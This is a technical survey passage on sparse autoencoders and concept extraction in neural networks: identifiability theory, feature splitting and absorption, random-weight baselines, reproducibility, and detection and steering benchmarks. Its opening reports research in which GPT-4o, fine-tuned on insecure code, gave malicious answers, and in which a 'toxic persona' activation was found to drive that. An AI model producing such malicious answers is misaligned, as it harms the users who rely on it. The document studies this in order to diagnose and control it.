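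The strongest case combines discovery with a direct intervention. Researchers had found that training GPT-4o on code with deliberate security flaws made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations before and after such training. Several of the entries that became more active seemed to represent characters or styles of speech. The most important one, which they called a "toxic persona", was strongly active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

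Comparing the two models narrowed the dictionary to a short list, and the examples that activated the entry most strongly suggested its name, so nobody had to guess in advance that a kind of character would connect insecure code with malicious advice. Neither step shows that the entry causes the behaviour, so Wang's group changed the entry's activity directly. Strengthening it in the original model produced malicious answers, and suppressing it in the retrained models reduced them. The entry's activity also helped predict which models would misbehave. These results are good evidence that the entry affects the behaviour, whether or not "toxic persona" is the best name for it.

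## When activations determine the concepts (theory, 2025 to 2026)

Strengthening the "toxic persona" entry changed what GPT-4o wrote, so its direction affects the output. But another dictionary might reconstruct the same activations equally well and divide the effect among several entries, none of which represents a persona. Concepts are identifiable if the activations and stated assumptions about them allow only one set of concepts, up to order and scale. Order and scale are ignored because renumbering the concepts, or doubling a concept vector while halving its coefficients, leaves every activation unchanged.

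### Two dictionaries for the same activations

The activations (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 3), used earlier to compare the extraction methods, do not determine a unique set of concepts. A dictionary containing the concepts (2, 1) and (1, 2) rebuilds them exactly, and so does one containing the axes (1, 0) and (0, 1). But the importances for (3, 3) are 3 and 0 with the first dictionary and 6 and −3 with the second. Counting the non-zero coefficients is one way to choose between such dictionaries.

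| Concepts | Coefficients for (2, 1) | Coefficients for (1, 2) | Coefficients for (3, 3) | Non-zero coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 4 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 3, 3 | 6 |
| (2, 1) and (3, 3) | 1, 0 | −1, 1 | 0, 1 | 4 |

A rule that favours few non-zero coefficients rules out the axes but ranks the other two dictionaries equally. Choosing between those two requires a ban on negative coefficients.

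Whether this choice is right depends on the network. Suppose its two units measure how bright and how large an object is. Every object has some brightness and some size, so the axes are the correct concepts, and the sparse dictionary replaces them with two mixtures of brightness and size. Sparsity suits concepts such as stripes or wheels, which most images lack. Sparsity is an assumption about the network, and we can't test it with the three activations.

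### Conditions that are known to be enough

Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, bring together three classical results, each with its own assumptions.

For activations to determine a sparse dictionary, each must be a weighted sum of at most $s$ concept vectors, and any $2s$ of these vectors must be linearly independent, so none is a combination of the others. If two different sets of coefficients gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would leave at most $2s$ concept vectors that cancel out, which independence rules out. The data must also contain every combination of $s$ concepts, at all strengths. If the concepts are grass, head and sky, with independent vectors and $s = 2$, mixtures of grass and head fill one plane, mixtures of grass and sky fill another, and the planes meet in the line that represents grass.

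For independent components, the concepts must vary independently, there can be no more of them than units, and at most one may follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. For mixtures, every activation must belong to exactly one concept, and each concept's activations must form a different Gaussian cloud.

The sparse case seems closest to language models, where concepts probably outnumber units and several occur at once, but its conditions are demanding. The triangle of French, code and sport has three vectors in two dimensions. Any two are independent but all three are not, so the result covers only $s = 1$. Many combinations of concepts may also never occur in the text a real model processes.

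Ordinary sparse autoencoders don't enforce the independence condition, so Squires and Ravikumar suggest checking it after training. An exact check is NP-hard, but a partial check is easy. If no two concept vectors have an absolute cosine above $\mu$, then any set of fewer than $1 + 1/\mu$ vectors is independent. With 50 active entries, $\mu$ would have to be below 1/99, or about 0.01. But among 32,000 vectors in 2,048 dimensions, the largest absolute cosine is at least 0.021, so a dictionary of this size cannot pass the easy check, even if it meets the condition.

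### Intersecting two sets of transformations

Squires and Ravikumar's main contribution is a theorem that reduces such proofs to one kind of calculation. The theorem applies to latent concept generative models, which have two parts. The concept distribution $Q$ determines how often concepts occur, how strongly, and in what combinations. The mixing kernel $K$ determines which activations a given set of concepts produces, possibly with some randomness. Together they determine a distribution of activations, and inverting the model to infer concepts from activations gives a concept extractor.

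Different models of how concepts produce activations can imply the same activations. Suppose a layer produces only two activations, $u$ and $v$, equally often. In one model, concepts A and B are equally common, A always produces $u$, and B always produces $v$. In another, A occurs in three quarters of inputs and produces $u$ two thirds of the time and $v$ otherwise, while B occurs in the remaining quarter and always produces $v$. Both models give $u$ half the time, but $v$ always comes from B in the first model and is equally likely to come from A or B in the second.

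The theorem considers transformations of the concepts' coefficients, such as swapping two concepts or blending them. For a transformation to give a rival explanation, two things must hold:

1. The transformed coefficients still follow a distribution that the assumptions allow. The transformations that meet this condition form the set $\mathcal{T}(\mathcal{Q})$.
2. Another permitted mixing kernel can compensate, so that the activations stay the same. These transformations form the set $\mathcal{T}(\mathcal{K})$.

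If $G$ contains only harmless changes, such as reordering and rescaling, then the concepts are identifiable whenever

$$\mathcal{T}(\mathcal{Q}) \cap \mathcal{T}(\mathcal{K}) \subseteq G.$$

The theorem also requires that different concepts produce distinguishable activations. It allows noise, provided the noise works the same way in every permitted model and doesn't hide differences between concept distributions.

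In the worked example, the transformation $(u_1, u_2) \mapsto (2u_1 + u_2,\; u_1 + 2u_2)$ turns the coefficients for (2, 1) and (1, 2) into coefficients for the axes. Another linear decoder can compensate for it, so it belongs to $\mathcal{T}(\mathcal{K})$. If the only assumption about the coefficients is that they aren't negative, it also belongs to $\mathcal{T}(\mathcal{Q})$, so NMF's constraints alone don't identify the concepts. Assuming that the coefficients are independent excludes it, because each new coefficient depends on both $u_1$ and $u_2$, so the two tend to rise together.

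The classical result on independent components follows in the same way. With linear mixing, $\mathcal{T}(\mathcal{K})$ contains every invertible linear transformation. If the concepts are independent and each has a variance of 1, the only linear transformations that can preserve these properties are rotations and reflections. For Gaussian concepts this is where the argument stops, since a round cloud looks the same after any rotation. Other distributions reveal the rotation. Two independent coin flips with values of 1 and −1 form the corners of a square. Turning the square by 45 degrees puts the corners on the axes, where one coordinate is zero whenever the other is not, so the new coordinates are no longer independent. Only reordering and reversing signs remain. (The paper lists only reordering, but reversing a concept's sign also preserves its independence and variance.)

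These guarantees assume unlimited data and that one of the permitted models is exactly right. Sparse autoencoders for language models are far from meeting the second assumption. Even at the estimated ceiling for Llama 3.1 8B, about a quarter of the variance was unexplained. Squires and Ravikumar list identifiability under wrong assumptions as an open problem. The theorem also doesn't cover the layers above the one under study, so the grass behind the St Bernard could be identifiable and still have no effect on the classification.

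More varied data can replace some of the assumptions. *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to activations collected under several known conditions, such as different environments or interventions. A rival explanation must then fit all the conditions at once. For example, suppose grass and the dog's head are independent Gaussian concepts whose activations form a round cloud in one collection of images. If grass varies twice as much as the dog's head in another collection, that cloud is stretched, and its long axis shows the grass direction. The researcher has to label which condition each activation came from but doesn't need to label the concepts.

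### What shapes a dictionary can find

A sparse autoencoder's assumptions about concepts are often implicit in its encoder. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives them from the region of activation space where each entry is active. An entry can represent exactly one concept only if this region matches the region the concept occupies.

With a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder, each entry responds to all activations on one side of a flat boundary. These autoencoders can therefore isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from all the others. Suppose "warm" lies in the middle of a line from cold to hot. Any single threshold that includes the warm activations also includes either the cold or the hot ones, so no entry can respond to "warm" alone.

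A TopK autoencoder keeps only the $k$ largest entries active, which gives the entries' regions more complicated boundaries. TopK assumes that concepts differ in angle and that they all need the same number of dimensions. If $k$ is 2, a concept gets two entries whether it needs one dimension or four. Hindupur and colleagues cite evidence that real concepts need different numbers of dimensions. For example, truth seems to need one dimension in language models, while the days of the week form a circle in two.

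The group designed an autoencoder, SpaDE, that allows for both curved boundaries and unequal dimensions. It found concepts that the standard designs missed. That is to be expected on data with these two properties, but the result still shows that a concept's absence from one dictionary is weak evidence that the network lacks it.

The circle of weekdays also shows why concepts are hard to count. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes methods that treat concepts as directions from methods that treat them as points. With directions, a group of entries together spans the plane of the circle, and no single entry has to represent a day. With points, the entries are landmarks along the circle, and there need not be seven of them.

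### Concept cones and human-chosen concepts

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) compares dictionaries by the activations they can build. A dictionary's concept cone contains every sum of its vectors with non-negative coefficients. The cone of (2, 1) and (1, 2) is the wedge between those two directions, while the cone of the axes is the whole quadrant of non-negative activations. The axes can build (2, 1), but building (1, 0) from (2, 1) and (1, 2) requires subtraction. This account fits NMF and sparse autoencoders well, but not PCA, whose coefficients can be negative.

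The group used cones to compare discovered concepts with human-chosen ones. Their reference was a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first predicts concepts chosen by people and then uses these predictions to choose a class. They measured four kinds of overlap:

- Coverage is the share of the human-chosen concept vectors, by squared length, that the discovered cone can rebuild with a penalty on using many entries.
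- $R^2$ measures how well a linear formula predicts the human-chosen concepts' values from the autoencoder's coefficients.
- The F1 score compares the 20 strongest concepts of each kind in the same image, after matching each discovered concept with the most similar human-chosen one.
- Alignment averages two correlations between each discovered concept and its best match, one for their directions and one for their values across images.

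The table compares trained TopK autoencoders with untrained ones.

| Measure | ResNet50, birds: trained | ResNet50, birds: untrained | DINOv2, ImageNet: trained | DINOv2, ImageNet: untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| $R^2$ | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| F1 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Alignment | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.16 |

The trained dictionaries contain most of the information about the human-chosen concepts, but they rarely have one entry per concept. Coverage is misleading here because untrained dictionaries score far higher than trained ones. Rocchi and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the wide cone that random vectors form.

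Another possible reason for the trained dictionaries' low coverage is that the bottleneck model's vectors detect concepts, while the dictionary's vectors rebuild activations. In the worked example, the dot product with (2/3, −1/3) gives the coefficient of (2, 1), since it equals 1 for (2, 1) and 0 for (1, 2). That detector lies outside the cone, so it would count as poorly covered even though the dictionary contains exactly the right concept.

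### Splitting, stitching and absorption

A further problem is that the concepts found depend on the dictionary's size. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues found that a single entry for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three in a larger dictionary, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting. Splitting would be harmless if larger dictionaries only added detail and eventually reached a complete list of basic concepts.

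Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this hope by stitching, which means inserting entries from a larger autoencoder's dictionary into a smaller one. They trained eight autoencoders with between 768 and 98,304 entries on one layer of GPT-2 Small, and also used two from Gemma Scope. If the reconstruction error falls after an entry is inserted, the entry adds information that the smaller dictionary missed. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had this information, and the stitched version counts it twice. In that case, they replaced the similar entries in the smaller dictionary with the new entry and entries related to it.

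Larger dictionaries contained both kinds of entry, so the smaller ones were incomplete. But some of the overlapping entries resembled several entries in the smaller dictionary, which suggests that they were combinations. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries, one for each colour and shape, needs two active entries to describe each coloured shape. A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination such as "blue square", needs only one, so a sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary.

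The same thing happens with the three activations. If we add (1, 1) to the dictionary of (2, 1) and (1, 2), the number of non-zero coefficients falls from four to three. With all vectors scaled to length 1, the coefficients add up to 8.7 instead of 8.9, so the L1 penalty also falls. The new entry then has all the importance of 3 for (3, 3), and (2, 1) has none for that image, although the network hasn't changed.

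Leask's group looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the concept vectors of the first. The meta-SAE split an entry for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Its own entries resembled those of smaller dictionaries. The group concludes that making dictionaries larger probably won't produce a single correct list of concepts, and advises trying several sizes for each task.

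This is good evidence that an autoencoder's size changes the kind of concept it finds, but weaker evidence that "Einstein" isn't a unit for the network. Max Planck was also a famous German scientist, so these three parts can't distinguish the two men, and the network may use whatever does distinguish them. The meta-SAE has its own size and sparsity, so its parts are no more certain to be basic than the original entries.

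A related problem, absorption, makes entries unreliable even when their meaning looks obvious. Suppose one entry responds to words that start with L and another responds to "lion". Training can reduce the sparsity penalty by including the L direction in the "lion" vector, so that "lion" needs one active entry instead of two. The L entry is then inactive on "lion", so ablating it there would have no effect, even if the model relied on the first letter.

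*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured splitting and absorption in Gemma Scope with classifiers that predict a word's first letter from a few dictionary entries. Adding a second entry improved the prediction sharply for L, which indicates that the concept had split, but made little difference for N. Splitting was more common in sparser dictionaries, and absorption was more common in wider, sparser ones. Enlarging a dictionary improves its reconstruction but can therefore make individual entries less dependable.

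### Whether the concepts form a hierarchy

Splitting would be less of a problem if the broad and narrow concepts formed a hierarchy, since a user could then choose a level of detail. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested six types of autoencoder on image activations from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma 4. For five types, they treated one entry as the parent of another if the first was usually active when the second was. They built these hierarchies from 500,000 images and evaluated them on another 500,000. The sixth type, H-SAE, has a built-in hierarchy.

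A good hierarchy should have children that are more specific than their parents and similar to one another. When a child is active, its parent should be too, and their activations should increase together. An ordinary TopK autoencoder did well on specificity and similarity, and about a third of its entries were part of the hierarchy for CLIP. But most hierarchies had only two levels. An autoencoder trained to rebuild each activation with several different numbers of active entries produced a deeper one, with 1,147 entries at the third level or deeper, compared with 80 for TopK.

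Some of the groupings made sense. One hierarchy put chickens under birds, and roosters, hens and eggs under chickens. It also put angels under birds, probably because of their wings. Another put swimming pools and billiard tables under "pool". They look different, but CLIP learned from captions, where they share a word.

Absorption remained the main obstacle. In the known form, a parent switches off when its child is active. Grandien and colleagues also found a softer form, in which the parent stays active but weakens as the child grows stronger. Their method for building hierarchies probably makes the known form look rarer than it is, because it doesn't count a feature as a parent if the feature is often inactive when the child is active. H-SAE avoids this problem, but its children were generally no more specific than their parents, so building in a hierarchy evidently doesn't make it meaningful.

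### Archetypal autoencoders

When the data allow many dictionaries, one remedy is to restrict the concept vectors. *Archetypal SAE* requires each one to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Convex NMF uses the same kind of average. In the worked example, this excludes the axes, because no such average of (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 3) points along (1, 0) or (0, 1).

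The constraint makes dictionaries from different training runs much more alike. Because it only removes options, it can't lower the best possible reconstruction error. The paper therefore introduces a relaxed version that allows small departures from the averages and reconstructs about as well as ordinary autoencoders. For rabbits, the relaxed version found separate concepts for ears, face, body and paws, a finer division than plain TopK gave. In the comparison by Rocchi's group, archetypal autoencoders also matched human-chosen bird concepts slightly better than TopK, with an F1 score of 0.099 against 0.093 on ResNet50.

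Like convex NMF, the strict version cannot recover a concept that never appears nearly alone. For example, it would miss brightness and size if every image mixed them as the three activations do.

Part of the gain in stability also comes from restricting the dictionary vectors. Any two averages of the three activations have a cosine of at least 0.8, so two dictionaries chosen at random from the permitted vectors would already look similar. This is the basis of Brzozowski and Chung's criticism. Subtracting the average activation makes the test fairer, but it still measures only agreement between runs. If the permitted dictionaries don't include the right one, the runs can agree on a wrong one.

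## Tests against known answers and random baselines (2025 to 2026)

Two training runs can produce the same wrong concepts, so researchers also need tests that can show a dictionary to be wrong. They can create data from known concepts and count how many a method finds. Nobody knows the right concepts for a real network, but researchers can still compare a method with a version of itself that has random parts. If the random version scores almost as well, the score is poor evidence that the method found anything.

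### Images built from known shapes

Yeh and colleagues tested their method on 15 artificial shapes, which students had to identify by eye. *ECLAD* (Posada-Moreno, Surya and Trimpe, 2022) uses pixel masks instead, with six new sets of simple images for classifying characters. In one set, each image combines elements such as the letter A or B, a plus sign and a background, and a mask marks the pixels of each element. The letter determines the class, and the other elements are equally common in both classes.

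The group trained several kinds of network on each set, with different random seeds, and ran the discovery methods on all of them. They located each discovered concept in each image and matched it to the closest element. Representation correctness measures whether the concepts cover the elements that determine the class. Importance correctness measures whether those concepts get the high importance scores.

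The group's own method, also called ECLAD, clusters pixels instead of segments. It enlarges the activation maps of several layers to the size of the image and joins them, giving each pixel one long vector, then groups the vectors with k-means. To measure a concept's importance for a class, it takes the dot product of each pixel's vector with the gradient of the class score and averages this over the concept's pixels. It then subtracts the average for images of other classes from the average for images of that class. A plus sign that raises the score for "A" equally in both classes therefore gets an importance of 0. ECLAD scored better than ACE and the method from Yeh's group on importance correctness, and about the same on representation correctness.

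These tests assume that the network learned the intended elements. A network might tell A from B by the top of the letter alone, and a method that correctly reported this would lose points for missing the rest. Posada-Moreno's group acknowledges the problem and keeps the images simple to make such shortcuts less likely.

The two scores can also rank methods differently, since a method can find the right part of the input but misjudge how much it matters. *CENDRe* (2026) applied similar tests to nine artificial sets of time series. A version of ECLAD had the best representation correctness on all nine, with an average of 0.741, but the lowest average importance correctness, 0.556. A variant of the paper's own method had the highest importance correctness, 0.858, but its representation correctness was 0.11 below ECLAD's.

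### Good reconstruction with the wrong concepts

For sparse autoencoders, the known answer can be a set of directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random vectors $f_i$ of length 1 in 100 dimensions and used them as the true concepts. Each activation was

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i,$$

where $b_i$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its strength, usually close to 1. On average, 20 concepts were present.

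The group trained four types of autoencoder: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which must also rebuild activations from smaller parts of its dictionary. All had 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active ones. These settings matched the correct size and sparsity, which nobody knows for a real network. A concept counts as recovered if its cosine similarity with some entry is above 0.8.

When all concepts were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no concepts; BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200. The group then varied the frequencies from about one activation in 16 to one in 300,000, because real dictionaries have a few common entries and many rare ones. With these frequencies, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the concepts and the others 7 to 9%, nearly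 all of them among the most common.

An autoencoder can explain so much with so few correct concepts partly because common concepts account for most of the variance. With the frequencies that Korznikov's group used, the most common 8% of concepts make up about 55% of all appearances, and therefore about 55% of the variance. The rarest half make up less than 1%, so an autoencoder loses almost nothing by ignoring them.

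Second, wrong entries can combine to rebuild a concept. Suppose the true concept is (1, 0) and the dictionary contains (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). Each entry has a cosine of 0.6 with the concept, too low to count as a match, but 5/6 of each adds up to (1, 0). This uses two entries for one concept, but in a large dictionary each entry can help rebuild several concepts. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest to any given activation typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with it, so that direction alone explains about 12% of the activation's squared length. Twenty directions chosen well from the same set can together explain most of it.

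TopK's near-perfect result shows that the activations contained enough information to find the concepts, at least when all the concepts were equally common. The other three types were trained on the same data but learned a different dictionary. Korznikov's group think TopK did better because it limits the number of active entries for each activation separately, which allows fewer alternative dictionaries.

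They also tested the four types on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark whose artificial concepts are correlated. The table gives the results with 20 active entries. The last column is the average cosine similarity between each true concept and its closest entry.

| Type | Explained variance | Average best cosine |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
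| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

Here the types that reconstruct better also recover the concepts better, so explained variance may help to rank designs. But a high value doesn't mean that most of the concepts are right.

The 7 to 9% recovery rate in Korznikov and colleagues' main test is not an estimate for language models, because concepts interfere with each other more in the test than in a real layer. With 20 random concepts in 100 dimensions, the other concepts typically change a concept's dot product by about 0.44, compared with a signal of 1. In a layer of Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, 160 random concepts would change it by only about 0.26. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, because the concepts in their main test are uncorrelated, but they don't account for this lower interference. Their result does show that good reconstruction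 doesn't guarantee correct concepts.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov's group next turned to real activations, mainly from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where the true concepts are unknown. They compared ordinary autoencoders with three versions in which one part stayed random:

- **Frozen decoder.** The concept vectors keep their random starting values. Training adjusts only the encoder, which decides when each entry is active and how strongly.
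- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The concept vectors can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. The encoder trains normally.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's weights stay random, so chance determines which inputs each entry responds to. Training adjusts the thresholds and the concept vectors.

All versions had 73,728 entries and trained on 500 million tokens. Besides reconstruction, the group measured three things.

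In the interpretability test, GPT-4o-mini described 200 randomly chosen entries, based on the texts that activated each one most. A second copy of the model then used each description to predict which of 100 other texts activate the entry. Half of those texts did, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Sparse probing tests whether a single entry can detect a given concept, such as a profession, a language or a news topic. It picks the entry whose average coefficient differs most between texts with and without the concept, then trains a classifier on that entry alone. Random guessing would again be right 50% of the time.

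The causal editing test tries to change one fact in the model without changing others. For "Paris is in France", it replaces some of the coefficients for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then output Japan as the country Paris is in, but still output French as the language spoken there. The test averages a score for changing the intended fact and a score for preserving the others.

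The table shows the results for BatchTopK with 160 active entries.

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The abstract compares random baselines with trained autoencoders, giving scores of 0.87 and 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 and 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 for editing. These figures are correct, but each baseline score comes from whichever baseline did best on that test. No single baseline matches the trained autoencoder on every test. The frozen decoder comes close on probing and does much worse on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse.

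The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value consists of 0.8 times that value plus 0.6 times a perpendicular direction learned in training. If the start is (1, 0) and the concept is (0, 1), the vector can move to (0.8, 0.6), whose cosine with the concept is 0.6. Two random vectors in this layer typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen vector has practically no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with a given concept, but training can still align the vector with that concept much more closely than chance would.

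They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which reduces the free part to about 0.31. Editing then fell only to 0.68, compared with 0.55 for completely frozen vectors. So random vectors need learned adjustments to reach most of the editing score, but small adjustments are enough.

Probing and the interpretability test both use only the coefficients. With a frozen decoder, the encoder that computes them is still fully trained, which helps explain the good probing score. The frozen encoder is therefore the stricter comparison for both tests, and it did worse. About 30% of its entries had an interpretability score above 0.7, while trained entries averaged 0.90. It scored 0.64 on probing, which is still well above chance. Korznikov's group attribute such results to the size of the dictionary, because some of 73,728 random directions will correlate with almost any concept.

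The group repeated the experiments on another layer of Gemma and on one layer of Llama 3 8B, with three seeds each. Across all layers and baselines, trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing, 20 of 30 on editing, and all 30 on explained variance. Training therefore usually helps, but often only slightly.

Some of the editing results are not very informative, because a score near 0.5 may mean only that the edit had no effect. An edit that changes nothing fails the first half of the test and passes the second. In the second Gemma layer, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51. On Llama, one frozen version explained none of the variance and scored exactly at chance on probing, yet its editing score was 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained autoencoder.

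Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than of autoencoders. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new design train the three baselines alongside it and report the gap on each test separately. This seems like good advice for existing designs too. An interpretability score of 0.88 is less impressive than it sounds, because concept vectors held close to random ones can also get it.

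### Networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model instead, training ordinary autoencoders on the activations of transformers whose weights still had their random starting values. Automatic interpretability scores could not be used to distinguish these transformers from trained ones.

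This is possible because a random network still receives real text as input. Each word enters as its own vector, and random layers scramble these vectors without making them all alike. An entry that responds to "Tuesday" can therefore exist in a network that has learned nothing about days, and a language model will easily describe it. The entry is interpretable and corresponds to a pattern in the activations, but that pattern comes from the text, and the network has not learned to use it.

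The two kinds of random baseline therefore expose different mistakes. If a partly random autoencoder scores well, the test may be too easy. If an autoencoder scores well on an untrained network, its concepts may describe the data rather than anything the network learned. Intervening on the trained network, such as by strengthening the "toxic persona" entry in GPT-4o, provides a kind of evidence that neither interpretability score can provide.

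### Whether the same entries come back

Many dictionaries also fail to be reproducible, which is a weaker requirement than being correct. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that language-model autoencoders differing only in their random seed learned substantially different entries, which agrees with the earlier results for image networks.

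In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) studied how much the amount of training data matters. They trained four types of autoencoder on three language models with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. They paired the entries of each dictionary one to one with those of its reference to maximize total cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the concept vectors. An entry has a "counterpart" if both pairings match it to the same reference entry, and is "shared" if both cosines are also at least 0.7.

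| Autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B | Tokens | Entries with a counterpart | Shared entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

Reconstruction was nearly as good with 25 to 50 million tokens as with 500 million, even though most of the entries still differed from the reference. Sparse probing scores hardly depended on the amount of data, and interpretability sometimes fell as the data grew. A researcher who checked only these scores would have had no reason to suspect that more data would change the concepts.

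An entry and its counterpart do not necessarily represent the same concept. In one weakly aligned pair, the entry from the autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens responded to the word "average" and nearby statistics, while its counterpart in the reference responded to mathematical formatting. In a pair with medium alignment, one entry responded to cancer and other diseases, and the other to mathematical expressions and code. Only the strongly aligned pair clearly matched, with both entries responding to comparatives such as those followed by "than".

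Even the shared entries may overstate how reproducible the concepts are. In two of the three example pairs, the matched entries have the same position in both dictionaries. This is very unlikely to happen by chance among thousands of entries, so the runs probably started from the same random vectors. If so, runs with different starting vectors would agree less. The better reproducibility of the ReLU autoencoders may have more to do with sparsity than with the type of autoencoder, because some of them used well over 1,000 entries per token, while BatchTopK used 80 or 160.

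Ghosh's group also trained autoencoders on activations chosen to lie far apart from one another, a sample that contained more of the unusually large activations than a random one. These autoencoders reconstructed ordinary activations less well than those trained on random samples, but got higher interpretability scores in 79% of the comparisons. Interpretability can therefore improve while the dictionary becomes less accurate, which is another reason not to treat it as a general measure of quality.

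Two runs can return different entries and still find the same thing. According to Ghosh and colleagues, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov and colleagues, 2026) found that the entries that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction and lie in small subspaces that do recur. Suppose one run returns the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and another returns (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). The cosine between entries from different runs is never above about 0.71, but both pairs span the same plane. The plane is then a better candidate for a concept than any of the four directions. This fits the view that some concepts are subspaces, though it doesn't help someone who wants to name or ablate a single entry.

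### Detecting and steering towards named concepts

A reliable dictionary entry for a concept should be useful to someone who already knows what to look for. Two large evaluations tested this in 2025, and *Position* summarises both.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. They trained one classifier on Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last token of each text and another on a sparse autoencoder's coefficients for the same activation. They repeated the comparison with few examples, unbalanced classes and wrong labels. The autoencoder gave no advantage in any of these settings.

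Wu, Arora and colleagues built AxBench, which uses 500 concepts to test detection and steering on Gemma 2. For detection, a language model wrote texts with and without each concept, and four simpler methods beat the autoencoder at telling them apart, including logistic regression on the activations and asking a language model directly. For steering, the model had to answer an ordinary question, such as where to travel, while bringing in a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A judge rated whether the answer was fluent, relevant and about the concept. Putting an instruction in the prompt and training the model further on suitable answers each worked better than strengthening the autoencoder's best entry.

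*Position* presents these results as the reason why Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave autoencoder research a lower priority in March 2025.

Arad's group has since achieved higher steering scores on AxBench by selecting dictionary entries for their effect on the output. So part of the original failure came from choosing the wrong entries rather than from the dictionary.

*Position* offers an explanation for the detection result. The coefficients are computed from the activation and reconstruct it imperfectly, so they contain less information about the concept than the activation does. With unlimited examples, a classifier trained on the activation should therefore do at least as well as one trained on the coefficients.

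But this doesn't explain the results with few examples. Suppose a dictionary had one entry that was active only for basketball players. Ten labelled names would be enough to find it, while a classifier trained on 3,584 raw numbers could easily fit an irrelevant pattern. Discarding information can therefore help if the right concept remains. Autoencoders showed no advantage with few examples, which suggests that such specific entries are less common than one would hope, at least for the concepts in these tasks.

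### Whether discovery escapes these results

*Position* argues that autoencoders suit unknown concepts rather than known ones. If so, these evaluations test the wrong use. A discovery method has to return a list of candidate concepts, which logistic regression can't do because it needs labelled examples of each concept first.

The paper's positive examples all involve a search for unknown concepts. HypotheSAEs found properties of headlines that predict how many readers click on them, and its hypotheses were more often statistically significant than those from topic models or from prompting a language model. Another study found that OLMo 2 13B handles archaic spellings in historical texts better than the 7B version. A third found that, in preference data used to train chatbots, people often chose toxic answers and often rejected answers emphasising environmental sustainability.

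*Position* also cites work by Lindsey and colleagues on how Claude writes rhymes. Given a line ending in "grab it", the model completed the couplet with "starving rabbit". An entry for "rabbit" was already active before the model began the second line, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme, and interventions supported this. The study used a method related to sparse autoencoders, and *Position* groups such methods together.

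An unreliable entry does less harm in this kind of work, because researchers can check a discovered concept without it. If an entry seems to respond to headlines about protests but misses a third of them, a detector built on it would miss them too. But a researcher who takes only the idea from the entry can label all the headlines directly, without the autoencoder, and test whether those about protests attract more readers.

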